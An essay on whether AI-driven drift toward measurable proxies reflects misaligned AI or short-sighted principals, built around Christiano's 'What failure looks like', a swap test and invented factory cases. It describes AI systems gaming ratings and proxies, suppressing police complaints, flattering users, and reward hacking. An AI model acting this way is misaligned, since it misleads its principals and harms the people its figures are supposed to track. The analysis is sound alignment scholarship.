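# Whether AI systems that chase measurable results are misaligned or are serving short-sighted people

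## The story of drifting metrics and the question it leaves open

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems might cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. In the scenario best known outside the field, a single powerful system turns on its makers and overwhelms them. In a slower but also influential scenario, companies, governments and individuals hand more and more of their work to AI systems that excel at improving whatever is measured, and over the years society comes to pursue its statistics at the expense of what people wanted them to track. People who take this scenario seriously disagree about whether it would come from AI systems that do not try to do what people want, or from people who want quick, measurable results and get them.

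The best-known version is Part I of *What failure looks like*, which Paul Christiano (2019), an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong. He wrote that none of its concerns were new. In the comments, he described Part I as the case "where our only problem is specifying goals". It does not require AI systems that try to expand their own influence. Part II deals with those systems and the sudden breakdown that might follow.

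A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an AI system or an employee acts, such as a user, a firm's management or a public official. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people care about. For example, reported crime is a proxy for safety. Drift is the growing gap, caused by the pursuit of proxies, between what a society's institutions pursue and what its people care about. Short-termism means giving later results less weight than the principal would endorse on reflection, or than the people affected would accept.

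Proxies and short-termism often go together, because figures for this quarter are easier to get than figures for the next twenty years. But they are different. A pension fund can patiently follow a poor proxy for decades. A shopkeeper with three weeks of cash left who thinks only about this month's sales is not short-termist if she would stand by that choice on reflection. A mayor near retirement who leaves a repair bill to a successor is short-termist if the residents would not accept the decision, even if the mayor would be content with it on reflection.

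### How the drift unfolds

Christiano begins with a voter named Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search for whatever the model predicts will win his vote. These methods suit any goal that gives a quick, measurable result. Helping Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants gives no such result, so the helper has to understand why the advice should lead to a good outcome. Christiano gives similar pairs, including raising someone's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life, and reducing reported crime versus preventing crime.

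Measurable goals were easier to pursue than other goals long before machine learning. Machine learning widens the gap because it works by trying enormous numbers of strategies and keeping those that score well. Deliberation about what kind of future people want has no score, so it gains much less. The claim is that people may go on thinking about the future as well as they ever did and still lose influence over it, because reasoning produced by trial and error becomes much stronger than theirs.

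People will try to harness this power by choosing proxies for what they care about, such as a company's profit. Profit is a fair guide to the value a company delivers to its customers as long as making something useful is the easiest way to earn money. But a strong enough search for profit also finds other ways to earn it, and Christiano expects the balance to shift over time towards manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Similarly, a police force can reduce complaints and make residents feel more secure by preventing crime, but it can also do so by hiding its failures, pressuring people who complain and creating a false sense of security.

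For a while, people can correct a proxy that goes wrong by improving it and forbidding the worst abuses. A city that catches its police discouraging complaints might, for example, add an anonymous survey of residents. Each repair requires someone to understand how the old measure failed. As the system grows more complex, this becomes too hard for human reasoning, and people hand the repairs over to trial and error as well. The automated repair process then needs its own measure of success, which can go wrong in the same way. Eventually, large attempts at reform meet resistance from what Christiano calls "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

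There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Much of the public has a vague sense of it, but the resulting reform movements are poorly aimed, and a state that slows down sharply falls behind its rivals in wealth and military power. Educated people disagree, partly because people really are getting richer. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Christiano compared humans to a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates never lead to anything, and who cannot find out what is happening or whom to hold accountable. He thought that by then people might have no other comparably efficient way to get things done.

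### What Christiano assumed about alignment

Christiano presented this as what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment", meaning if AI systems are not trying to do what their principals want. He repeated the condition in the comments and added that in his median forecast, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Clarke (2020) included the same condition in a five-step summary of Part I in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, writing that machine learning is especially good at pursuing easily measured goals, assuming that nobody has a satisfactory technical solution to intent alignment.

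An example from the comments shows the sort of system Christiano had in mind, one built to take actions that it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable. It would probably not kill people, since that would look terrible on video. But the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong in ways too complicated for the raters to grasp, so the system could get good ratings without giving the raters what they wanted.

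Read strictly, Part I is about AI systems with the wrong aims, but its story also depends on the people around them. Christiano expected machine learning to "combine with and amplify existing institutional and social dynamics" that already favour measurable goals. He also expected legitimate arguments about whether the AI systems' long-term purposes were much worse than those of public companies' shareholders or corrupt officials.

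Clarke emphasised this human side. Firms want profit and politicians want re-election, and those who don't use AI to get them lose ground to those who do. One of Clarke's examples is a US police department with a crime target and a tight budget. Instead of hiring staff to think the problem through, the department predicts crime with a cheap algorithm that is biased against people of colour. A chief who sees the harm has little room to act, because reported crime would probably rise and the chief's career would suffer. Clarke's account includes both causes, since engineers do not know how to build an algorithm that pursues fairness and the department is rewarded for its crime figure.

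Replying to Clarke, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the case showed short-termism. He argued that someone with full power and a long view might still prefer less crime at lower cost with a biased algorithm to more crime at higher cost with biased humans. Clarke agreed, and added that the choice should also consider how far it entrenches such algorithms. Shah's doubt applies well beyond policing. To tell whether an official who follows a number is short-sighted, one needs to know what the official would choose on reflection and what the people affected would accept.

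In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a regular writer on the forum, questioned what the problem included. Wei Dai had listed further dangers, including AI-powered propaganda that leaves everyone "effectively insane". Christiano classed this as a different problem, not related to intent alignment as such. Wei Dai replied that it looked like an extreme case of getting what one can measure, and asked what anyone should do differently depending on the category. Both had a point. An AI system that floods a country with propaganda on a party's orders may be doing exactly what the party wants, in which case its alignment has not failed. But the harm still arises in the way Part I describes, because persuasion is much easier to measure than helping people find the truth.

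### Early objections

Several readers in 2019 thought Christiano's post described an old problem. Tobias Baumann commented that humans often optimise for what is easy to measure, especially in organisations, and asked why powerful AI should make this worse. He called these "perennial issues" that advanced AI might aggravate or relieve. Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether the post was about a future catastrophe or current events. He thought such problems were already bad before machine learning, that existing systems had made them much worse, and that civilisation had little ability left to achieve anything that a short feedback loop cannot measure.

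Christiano replied to Baumann that machine learning is to a large extent a few techniques of the form "try a bunch of things and do more of what works". That is a reason to expect more of an old problem, because a manager who wants a better figure can try a handful of methods in a year, while an automated search can try vastly more. Christiano conceded that a comparative advantage in measurable goals is not a necessary feature of AI, and said that getting past it requires, in some real sense, "solving alignment". His answer explains why drift might speed up, but not how much of the drift, old or new, comes from the aims of AI systems.

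Another commenter, John Maxwell, suggested applying the technique to the measures themselves, by trying many and seeing which generalises best. This might well delay the trouble, but somebody still has to judge what counts as generalising well, and in Christiano's story people eventually hand that judgement over to another measurable test.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply from December 2019, offers a reassuring example from the history of computing. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving a large class of optimisation problems. He applied it to his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. Its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave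 up and ate a common-sense diet. The anecdote is good evidence that people do not follow an optimiser blindly when its mistakes are obvious. But a mayor who sees the number of complaints fall cannot tell from the count whether the police are doing good work or complaints are being suppressed.

Clarke thought AI would make the old abuses harder to catch. In Clarke's view, people who tamper with figures tend to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, the New York police's system of management by crime statistics, but machine learning systems are hard to interpret. Shah replied that engineers can look inside such a system more easily than inside a human head, so replacing individual employees with AI need not make tampering harder to find. Shah agreed, though, that a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be more opaque than the institution. A third participant,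 Ofer, was less reassured even about individual jobs, because it is much harder to learn why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post than to ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page.

### The swap test

A thought experiment, the swap test, helps to separate the possible causes. An AI system is faithful, in the sense used here, if it is intent-aligned to its principal, whatever that principal wants. The question is whether the drift would continue if every AI system in the world were replaced with a faithful one. The users, managers and officials would stay the same, as would their targets, rivals and deadlines. The only change would be in AI motivation, meaning what the systems are in fact trying to bring about.

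Suppose that complaints against a city's police have halved although the police treat residents no better than before. Perhaps the chief wanted better policing, but the AI system in charge of complaints learned to make them hard to file. A replacement faithful to the chief would stop doing that, or at least tell the chief. Or perhaps the chief wanted a low number before a budget hearing and did not much care how it came about. A faithful replacement would then keep making complaints hard to file. The figures are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone whether the system is misaligned or is serving a short-sighted chief.

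If the drift stops after the swap, the AI systems' aims were causing it, and technical alignment work can fix it. If the drift continues unchanged, better alignment alone won't end it, and a remedy has to change what principals want, what they can check, or the pressures they work under. The drift might also slow without stopping, in which case the size of the slowdown shows how much the AI systems' aims contributed. Nobody can run this test on a whole society, so evidence about its outcome has to be indirect.

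The long history of gamed statistics shows that drift can occur without misaligned AI, but the additional drift that AI brings could still come entirely from AI systems with the wrong aims. Some early commenters expected good AI to put things right. Under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman predicted that people with fairly aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely reverse problems such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook. Shah leaned towards thinking that AI would improve human reasoning enough to solve Part I by default. If either forecast is right, the swap would end the drift, provided that people choose to use the help in that way. Mowshowitz had reason to doubt that they would, because he found it nearly impossible to sell people on concerns that nobody can measure, even on LessWrong.

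## What doing what the principal wants includes

The swap test replaces every AI system with one that tries to do what its principal wants. But people often want incompatible things, and may want something today that they would reject after an hour's thought. The test's result therefore depends on which of their wants the replacement systems serve.

### Intent alignment

In 2018, Christiano defined an AI system A as aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this intent alignment, for instance in his interview with Filan. His model was a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant may still misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or not know that the employer would mind it. Learning more would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned, because the definition covers only motives, not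 knowledge or ability.

In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers would distinguish two readings of the claim that A is trying to do what H wants. On the de re reading (Latin for "about the thing"), the claim is false, because it means that A is trying to get the particular thing H wants, which is oranges. On the de dicto reading ("about what is said"), it means that A aims to do what H wants, whatever that turns out to be. This is true, since A is buying apples only because it believes H would like them. Christiano meant the de dicto reading, so he counted buying the apples as aligned behaviour.

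The AI system that makes complaints against the police hard to file may do so only because it wrongly believes that the chief cares about nothing but the number of complaints. If it would stop once it learned otherwise, it is intent-aligned but misinformed. However, Christiano expected an aligned system to ask questions, weighing how much a decision matters to H, how sure it is of H's wishes and how annoying the question would be. Such a system would therefore normally check with the chief before doing anything so drastic, unless the chief preferred not to be asked.

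Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise". He thought the phrase "what H wants" was even more problematic than "trying", and he considered clarifying it part of the alignment problem.

### Five possible targets

A system could serve at least five things: the principal's literal instruction, the intention behind it, what the principal prefers now, what the principal would prefer on reflection, and the principal's interests, whether or not the principal would endorse them. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, gave a similar list in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) and raised objections to every item.

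Hardly anyone argues that an AI system should follow instructions literally. Gabriel illustrates the problem with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and an AI system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Doing what the person intended avoids such accidents, but a person can intend something foolish, misinformed or harmful.

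An intention concerns one order, while a present preference covers everything the person wants at the moment, including things they would never put in writing. Gabriel discussed what economists call revealed preference, in which the system infers what people want from what they do. This is difficult because many different sets of aims can explain the same behaviour, and because people's choices can harm them through ignorance, addiction or hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting is a pull towards immediate rewards so strong that people abandon plans they made when the reward was far off. People also adapt to deprivation and come to want less than they deserve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, since clicking on a link need not benefit the person or reflect their values.

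A person's preference on reflection is what they would want if they were informed and thinking clearly. It corrects many mistakes, but nobody can observe it directly, so whoever builds the system has to decide how to correct the preferences people show. A person's interests are what is good for them, such as health, security, education and friendship. Gabriel thought people disagree less about these than about which goals are rational, and that a system serving them would not help anyone harm themselves.

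Three invented cases show how much the choice matters. A factory manager tells an AI system to cut maintenance by a fifth this quarter to meet a cost target. A user who hopes to open a café tells a chatbot to say the plan is good. A health official wants the hospital waiting list below 10,000 by polling day.

| What the system serves | The manager | The user | The official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal instruction | Drops any jobs that add up to a fifth, including a safety inspection | Replies that the plan is good | Strikes off patients who did not answer a letter |
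| Intention | Saves money where it least disturbs production and keeps the inspection | Encourages the user by pointing to the plan's real strengths | Treats more patients, starting with the quickest operations |
| Present preference | Also times the work so that breakdowns come after the manager's promotion | Goes on agreeing for as long as the user enjoys it | Also keeps the neglected long cases out of reports until after the vote |
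| Preference on reflection | Does what the manager would decide after studying the repair bill two years ahead | Warns about the rent, because the user would rather know before signing a lease | Does what the official would decide after learning what happens to the long cases |
| Interests | Protects the manager's career, health and reputation | Warns about the rent even if the user would always prefer not to know | Protects the official's reputation and avoids tricks likely to cause a scandal |

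The user is better off if the system follows what they would want on reflection instead of what they want now, because the person who enjoys the flattery would also lose money on the café. Reflection may not change what the manager and the official want. A manager who will be in another job when the machines fail can study the forecast carefully and still want the cut. Gabriel made the general point by drawing on David Hume, who held that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming others. Serving the principal's interests doesn't solve this either, since winning the election may well be in the official's interest.

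Gabriel therefore added a sixth target, values, meaning what the AI system morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society. This target can take into account the claims of other people, including those not yet born, but someone has to decide whose values to use. A system that serves reflective preferences prevents only the short-termism that its principal would reject after thinking. It would cooperate fully with a manager who has thought the matter through and still wants to leave the consequences to someone else.

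### Wei Dai's objection

In a comment on Christiano's 2018 post, Rohin Shah praised its definition of alignment for separating the task of building an AI system that is trying to do what people want from the task of making that system competent enough to succeed. Shah thought the first task contained the major, urgent difficulty, because a system that is trying to help may make mistakes but is much less likely to cause something like human extinction.

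Wei Dai found the split useful but objected to where it put some problems. It treated as matters of competence both helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems. This implied that the two problems mattered less, but Wei Dai considered them crucial and urgent. Wei Dai also expected readers to confuse this meaning of "alignment" with the broader one used by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, which was making advanced AI turn out well. Readers who saw that Christiano was optimistic about alignment might conclude that the whole problem of good outcomes was nearly solved.

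Wei Dai also thought that aligned AI systems could damage people's values without meaning to. They might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up, or offer pleasures much harder to resist than today's video games. They might also produce philosophical arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive, "at our own request or in a sincere attempt to help us". The user with the café plan is a small example, since after a year of praise on request they may have lost the habit of checking plans.

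Christiano replied that it was bad to use a definition to settle priorities, and that he shouldn't have written that the excluded problems were much less urgent. He wanted to keep them separate from alignment because they seemed conceptually different and people could reasonably rank them differently. He added that it was not obvious that alignment should come first. In the interview with Filan three years later, he still kept the excluded problems separate but took them very seriously. Among the risks of AI other than misalignment, he was most scared that humanity would go wrong in its long process of working out what it wants, since it would not get many tries.

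Shah's reply was more optimistic. He thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated system to realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until people understand them. He was less hopeful about defending against manipulation, which takes great competence and leaves no time to learn, but he considered that problem further off. Wei Dai agreed that a system would easily see that it should help, "but actually helping seems much harder". A system also cannot tell which actions are high-impact or irreversible without already knowing much about what people value.

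Shah's argument works best for principals who want to understand their values better. The official wants a shorter list by polling day and may not want to discuss what hospitals are for. In that case, a system that serves the official's present preference would not raise the subject.

Later in the discussion, Christiano said he used "want" broadly, to mean "some hard-to-define idealization" of a person's wishes, and that adding "truly" or "normatively" would only be emphasis. Wei Dai, who had forgotten this or not realised it, replied that most readers take "want" to mean what a person currently believes they want, and asked how Christiano would define the idealisation. Christiano left the definition open, but if "want" means an idealised want, the manager's AI system should already be serving what the manager would decide after careful thought.

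### Judging from later preferences

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, proposed a formal way to account for reflection. They argued that people's preferences come in layers, from momentary urges to lasting values, and that they change over time, partly through interacting with AI systems. They therefore included the person's preferences in the mathematical description of the situation, so that an AI system's actions can change those preferences as well as the outside world.

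Write θ_t for the person's preferences at time t and τ for the whole course of events from the start to a final time T, including how the preferences develop. D(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied the person is with that course of events when judging it by the preferences they hold at the end. It is high if the person would then prefer some readily available change to what happened. The condition that Kanwal and Tran call reflective endorsement requires this dissatisfaction to stay below a tolerance ε:

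D(τ; θ_T) < ε

In the café case, the user enjoys the chatbot's praise at the time. Two years later, with the café closed and the lease still running, the user wishes the chatbot had mentioned the rent. D is therefore high, and the condition correctly rules out the flattery.

The verdict depends heavily on T, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledged when they called reflective endorsement "horizon-relative". The official has no regrets if T is polling day, but five years later may be ashamed of what happened to the patients with long cases, or may have become a minister and forgotten them. The designer who chooses T decides how short-sighted the system may be. Kanwal and Tran mentioned alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a period or adding up later regrets with less weight on distant ones, but someone would still have to choose the period or the weights.

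A worse problem is that the AI system may itself have shaped the preferences used to judge it. A chatbot that flatters a user every day for years may produce a user who likes nothing better and looks back with complete satisfaction, so D is zero. Christiano told Filan that a society that goes down a bad path is "by construction now happy with where you are". To guard against this, Kanwal and Tran added a condition that limits the AI system's influence. They measure the gap between the person's expected preferences under the AI system and those under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The gap must stay below one limit at every moment, and the sum of the gaps over time must not exceed another.

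Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how much the user prefers praise to accuracy. With an ordinary friend, which is the baseline, the user would stay at 4. With the flattering chatbot, the user goes from 4 to 5, 6 and 7 over successive years. The gaps from the baseline are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. If the limit on the total is 5, the condition rules out the chatbot, however pleased the user is at the end.

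The extra condition helps, but it depends on the baseline, and an ordinary friend may flatter too. Kanwal and Tran conceded that comparing with no intervention works for preventing manipulation but fails when people's preferences are already on a harmful path, as with addiction or discrimination, because helping them would mean changing those preferences a great deal. They also proposed that an AI system should not, on average, increase people's factual errors about matters that affect what they want. This could catch a chatbot that lets the user believe the rent is affordable, but not one that, without saying anything false, teaches the user to care less about money.

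Judging by earlier preferences would be no more neutral, since it would let a person's younger self overrule everything they have learned since. Kanwal and Tran described an attempt by Carroll and colleagues to avoid choosing between sets of preferences by approving only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every relevant set. Doing nothing always passes that test, so the approach would probably often lead to inaction.

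### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A system could be accused of this if it ignores what the user asks for because it has concluded that the user would want something else on reflection. It might be wrong about the user, and no one would discover the error because the user never does the reflecting. A system that serves the user's interests is more paternalistic still, because it would override even a user who had thought the matter through.

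OpenAI addressed this problem in the latest version of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage. OpenAI warned against a model that follows instructions only literally or aims for immediate approval, and also against one that privately decides what someone really wants, "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI instead wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and to raise these points when appropriate. The model should not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email and is likely to regret it, the model can mention this, but the user decides whether to send it.

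This is a good answer when the person who decides also bears the consequences. The user hears about the rent and can still open the café. It also takes into account that silence influences people. Kanwal and Tran argued that a system that structures how people make choices is never neutral, so a chatbot that always defers to the user's mood affects what the user comes to want as surely as one that gives advice.

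This answer doesn't fully prevent drift, because a principal can go ahead after being warned. The manager sees the forecast repair bill, thinks about the promotion and orders the cut anyway. If the system carries it out, the machines wear out just as they would have without the warning. OpenAI's approach removes the short-termism that comes from not thinking ahead, but not the kind that persists after a clear warning.

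However, refusing to help the official hide long cases would not be paternalism, because the aim would be to protect patients from the official. Gabriel cited John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that people should be free to act as they wish unless this harms someone else. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) offered a way to build in such limits. They argued that because preferences change and depend on context, a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, and other AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles. Everyone with a relevant stake should help negotiate these standards. An accountant who refuses to backdate an invoice is following professional standards and need not guess what the client would want on reflection. Similarly, an AI system that compiles waiting lists could refuse to remove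 patients who are still ill. Such a system would sometimes defy its principal, so it would not be faithful in the sense the swap test requires.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company wrote in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It organised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI called faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company uses "human agency" to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose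 and act for themselves.

Of the five targets, this comes closest to the present preference with help from reflection. Mowshowitz reported that the model should check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection. The user's choice then stands, within the limits set by OpenAI and the application's developer. OpenAI gives other people some protection under harm minimisation, which includes the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and under care, which includes the circumstances of those affected and relevant professional norms. But it also moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects to a level that lets users explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the move, though the answer he got from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, was that it made no practical difference. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious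 answers and so teach little about hard cases. The manager who has read the forecast and still wants the cut would be a hard case.

Anthropic took a different approach with its model, Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a document that describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have and explains why. Mowshowitz contrasted the document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thought the latest Model Spec had, if anything, widened the difference. He was sorry that OpenAI had dropped sections on loving humanity and being curious, which it classed as style guidance. For a user's long-term interests, the main difference is who decides how far the model should go to protect them. OpenAI has decided much of this in advance by telling the model to raise a concern and leave the decision to the user. A model that works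 from character has to judge for itself what concern for this user requires, which could make it better at unusual cases but harder to predict.

Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. Anthropic wrote that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' rules, describes a real case resembling that of the user who wants agreement. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec prohibited this.

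### How far the dispute is verbal

Suppose a manager orders the cut in a hurry but would withdraw it after a day's thought, and an AI system carries it out because the manager wants it now. On the narrow reading of "want", which covers only present wishes, the system is aligned and the manager is short-sighted. On the wide reading, the system is misaligned because it did not do what the manager would want on reflection. People who disagree about this may agree about everything the system did, why it did it and what the repairs will cost, and to that extent they disagree only about what "want" means.

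Wei Dai and Christiano came close to agreeing on what to call the two problems. Shah had suggested "AI motivation" for the narrow problem and "alignment" for the broad one. Christiano disliked this, partly because most people already used "alignment" for the narrow problem and "motivation" made AI systems sound too human. He proposed "beneficial AI" for the broad problem. Wei Dai thought that was the best choice on the merits of the terms alone, and would have been happy with it if everyone could agree to switch.

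The choice of reading still affects what the swap test can measure. On the wide reading, the replacement systems serve what principals would want on reflection, so the swap by definition removes any drift that principals would then reject. All of that drift counts as misalignment, and the test cannot show how much of it comes from hasty or short-sighted wants. On the narrow reading, the replacement systems serve what principals want now, including any wish to hear warnings or be spared them. Any drift that continues because principals want quick results therefore comes from the principals. The swap test needs the narrow reading, and a faithful AI system is one aligned in that sense.

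Both readings assume we know who the principal is. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs". A feed that keeps people scrolling for longer than they intended is misaligned if it is supposed to serve them, but it may be aligned if its principal is the company that runs it and profits from the extra time. An official may also understand exactly what will happen to the patients with long cases and still decide to leave them until after the election. An AI system that helps is aligned with the official on either reading, and is misaligned only if it is also supposed to serve the patients.

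## Three sources of drift and how to tell them apart

Drift toward quick results can come from what the principal prefers, what the principal can verify, or what the AI system is trying to do. In the first case, a faithful AI system gives the principal what they want, as when an official knowingly leaves long cases until after an election. In the other two, the principal wants lasting results but gets quick ones, either because they cannot tell the difference in time or because the AI system is trying to do something else.

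### Three factories

Anna, Bruno and Carla each manage a factory with ageing machines, and each uses an AI system to decide how the maintenance crew spends its time. An hour of quick fixes, such as tightening a worn belt, prevents 3 hours of stoppages this year and none next year. An hour of lasting repairs, such as replacing the bearing that wears the belt out, prevents 1 hour of stoppages this year and 4 next year. In all three factories, the crew does only quick fixes.

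Let w be the weight a manager gives to an hour saved next year, where an hour saved this year counts as 1. An hour of quick fixes is then worth 3 and an hour of repairs is worth 1 + 4w, so the manager prefers repairs if

1 + 4w > 3, which means w > 0.5

Anna's w is 0.4, so she values an hour of repairs at 2.6 and prefers the quick fixes, which her AI system faithfully provides. At her current w, she loses nothing. If she later decides that w should have been 0.9, she will regret a loss of 1.6 for every hour the crew worked. But a low w isn't necessarily short-sighted. If the owners plan to close the factory this winter, even 0.4 is too high.

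Bruno's w is 0.9, so he values an hour of repairs at 4.6 and wants repairs made. But he sees only this year's stoppages. One vendor's faithful system makes repairs and prevents 1 hour of stoppages this year for each hour worked. A rival's system pursues this year's figure and prevents 3. At renewal, Bruno gives the contract to the rival and, by his own valuation, loses 1.6 for each hour worked. His problem is a verification limit, because he cannot check in time to act whether the work served his real goal or only the proxy. Next year's stoppages will come too late to help him, and they will also depend on the number of orders and on what the rival did.

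Carla's w is also 0.9, but her engineers can inspect a machine and tell her whether the crew has repaired it properly. Her AI system learned from old records that scored each job by the following week's stoppages, so it still seeks quick fixes even though Carla has told it that she wants repairs. She too loses 1.6 an hour. She knows this, but the loss will continue until someone retrains the system or sells her a better one.

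### Three tests

A visitor would see the same work in every factory. To find the cause, one can install a faithful AI system, which is the swap test on a small scale. One can also tell the manager how the work turns out in the long run, or reward the manager for results over two years instead of one.

| | Anna (case A) | Bruno (case B) | Carla (case C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the drift | Her preference | His verification limit | The AI system's motivation |
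| Loss per hour by the manager's own weights | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Install a faithful system | Quick fixes continue | Repairs begin, but Bruno may cancel the contract | Repairs begin and continue |
| Tell the manager the long-run result | Repairs begin if she changes her mind | Helps only if he learns each vendor's results before renewal | She already knows, and the system keeps making quick fixes |
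| Reward the manager for two years' results | Repairs begin if the reward is large enough | Little changes | Little changes |

Changing people's information and changing their rewards reveal different kinds of short-termism. If Anna has never seen figures covering two years, she may change her mind on learning that an hour of repairs prevents 5 hours of stoppages over that time and an hour of quick fixes only 3. If she knows this but expects to be in another job by then, the figures won't change her mind, though a bonus that depends on next year's stoppages might. A bigger bonus could also lead Bruno to spend more on inspections, which would help if checking is expensive but not if it is impossible.

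The tests are less reliable when several causes occur together. Suppose a fourth manager, Dora, has Anna's preference, Bruno's poor information and Carla's badly trained system. A faithful system would still make quick fixes, because Dora wants them. A new bonus might make her want repairs, but her old system would go on making quick fixes and she would not notice. Each cause is enough on its own to prevent lasting repairs, so anyone who tried one remedy at a time would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that none of the causes mattered. The shares of drift due to each source therefore need not add up to 100 per cent, and there is no single correct figure for how much of the drift in a factory like Dora's is the AI system's fault.

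### Why Bruno's case is the hard one

The swap test replaces every AI system at once, including the one Bruno's rival vendor sells, so Bruno would have no quick-fix system to switch to and the repairs would continue. By that test, his drift comes from the aims of AI systems, just as Carla's does. In practice, though, a faithful system has to compete with others for the contract, and Bruno cannot confirm that his is faithful.

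The vendor could explain that this year's figure is poor because the system is making lasting repairs, but a vendor whose system was bad at maintenance would say the same. Suppose a bad system prevents 1 hour of stoppages this year and none next year. Let p be the probability that a system with this poor figure is really making lasting repairs. Keeping it is worth 1 + 3.6p to Bruno on average, against 3 for the rival's system, so he should keep it only if p is above about 0.56. If he thinks one in three such vendors is telling the truth, he is right to switch, even though he cares a lot about next year.

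Bruno and Anna both reject a system that makes repairs and choose one that makes quick fixes, so their choices alone don't show that either of them is short-sighted. A faithful system might try to keep Bruno's contract by spending part of its time on quick fixes, but he would then get fewer of the repairs he wanted.

### The economics of unmeasured work

Economists studied this problem long before anyone studied it in AI. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent, such as a worker or contractor, who divides limited attention among several tasks. The principal who hires the agent can measure performance on some of the tasks, perhaps with errors, and pays a fixed amount plus a bonus for each measured result. If attention is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others.

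They illustrated this with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was found to have given pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

A bonus can be harmful even if it rewards something the principal wants. In one case Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder takes care over details. They assumed that a job done with no care is worthless, and that the builder will do some work without a bonus. If the homeowner pays extra for speed, the builder focuses only on speed and the result is worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, because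 with a flat fee the builder has no reason to favour speed and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of equipment is closer to the factories. A worker makes goods for sale now and looks after a machine, and nobody can measure how the machine's value changes. If the firm owns the machine, the best contract again pays a flat wage. If the worker owns it, the firm can safely offer strong rewards for output, because the worker bears the cost of neglecting the machine. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why people who ran fast-food restaurants as franchises kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay.

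Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that Bruno should pay a flat fee and ask for repairs. But as long as he bases renewal of the contract on this year's figure, the renewal works like a large bonus for quick fixes. They also noted that if the agent and the principal share an objective, the best outcome requires no incentive pay. A faithful AI system would be such an agent, provided that Bruno kept it.

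Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted the model to AI. They described the quality of a system's work by several dimensions, of which its evaluators measure only some. A number λ between 0 and 1, which they call the alignment gap, describes how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour in place of the principal's real goal. If the principal gives a dimension the weight w and the evaluation gives it the weight r, the system acts as if its weight were

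λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured dimension, and (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one

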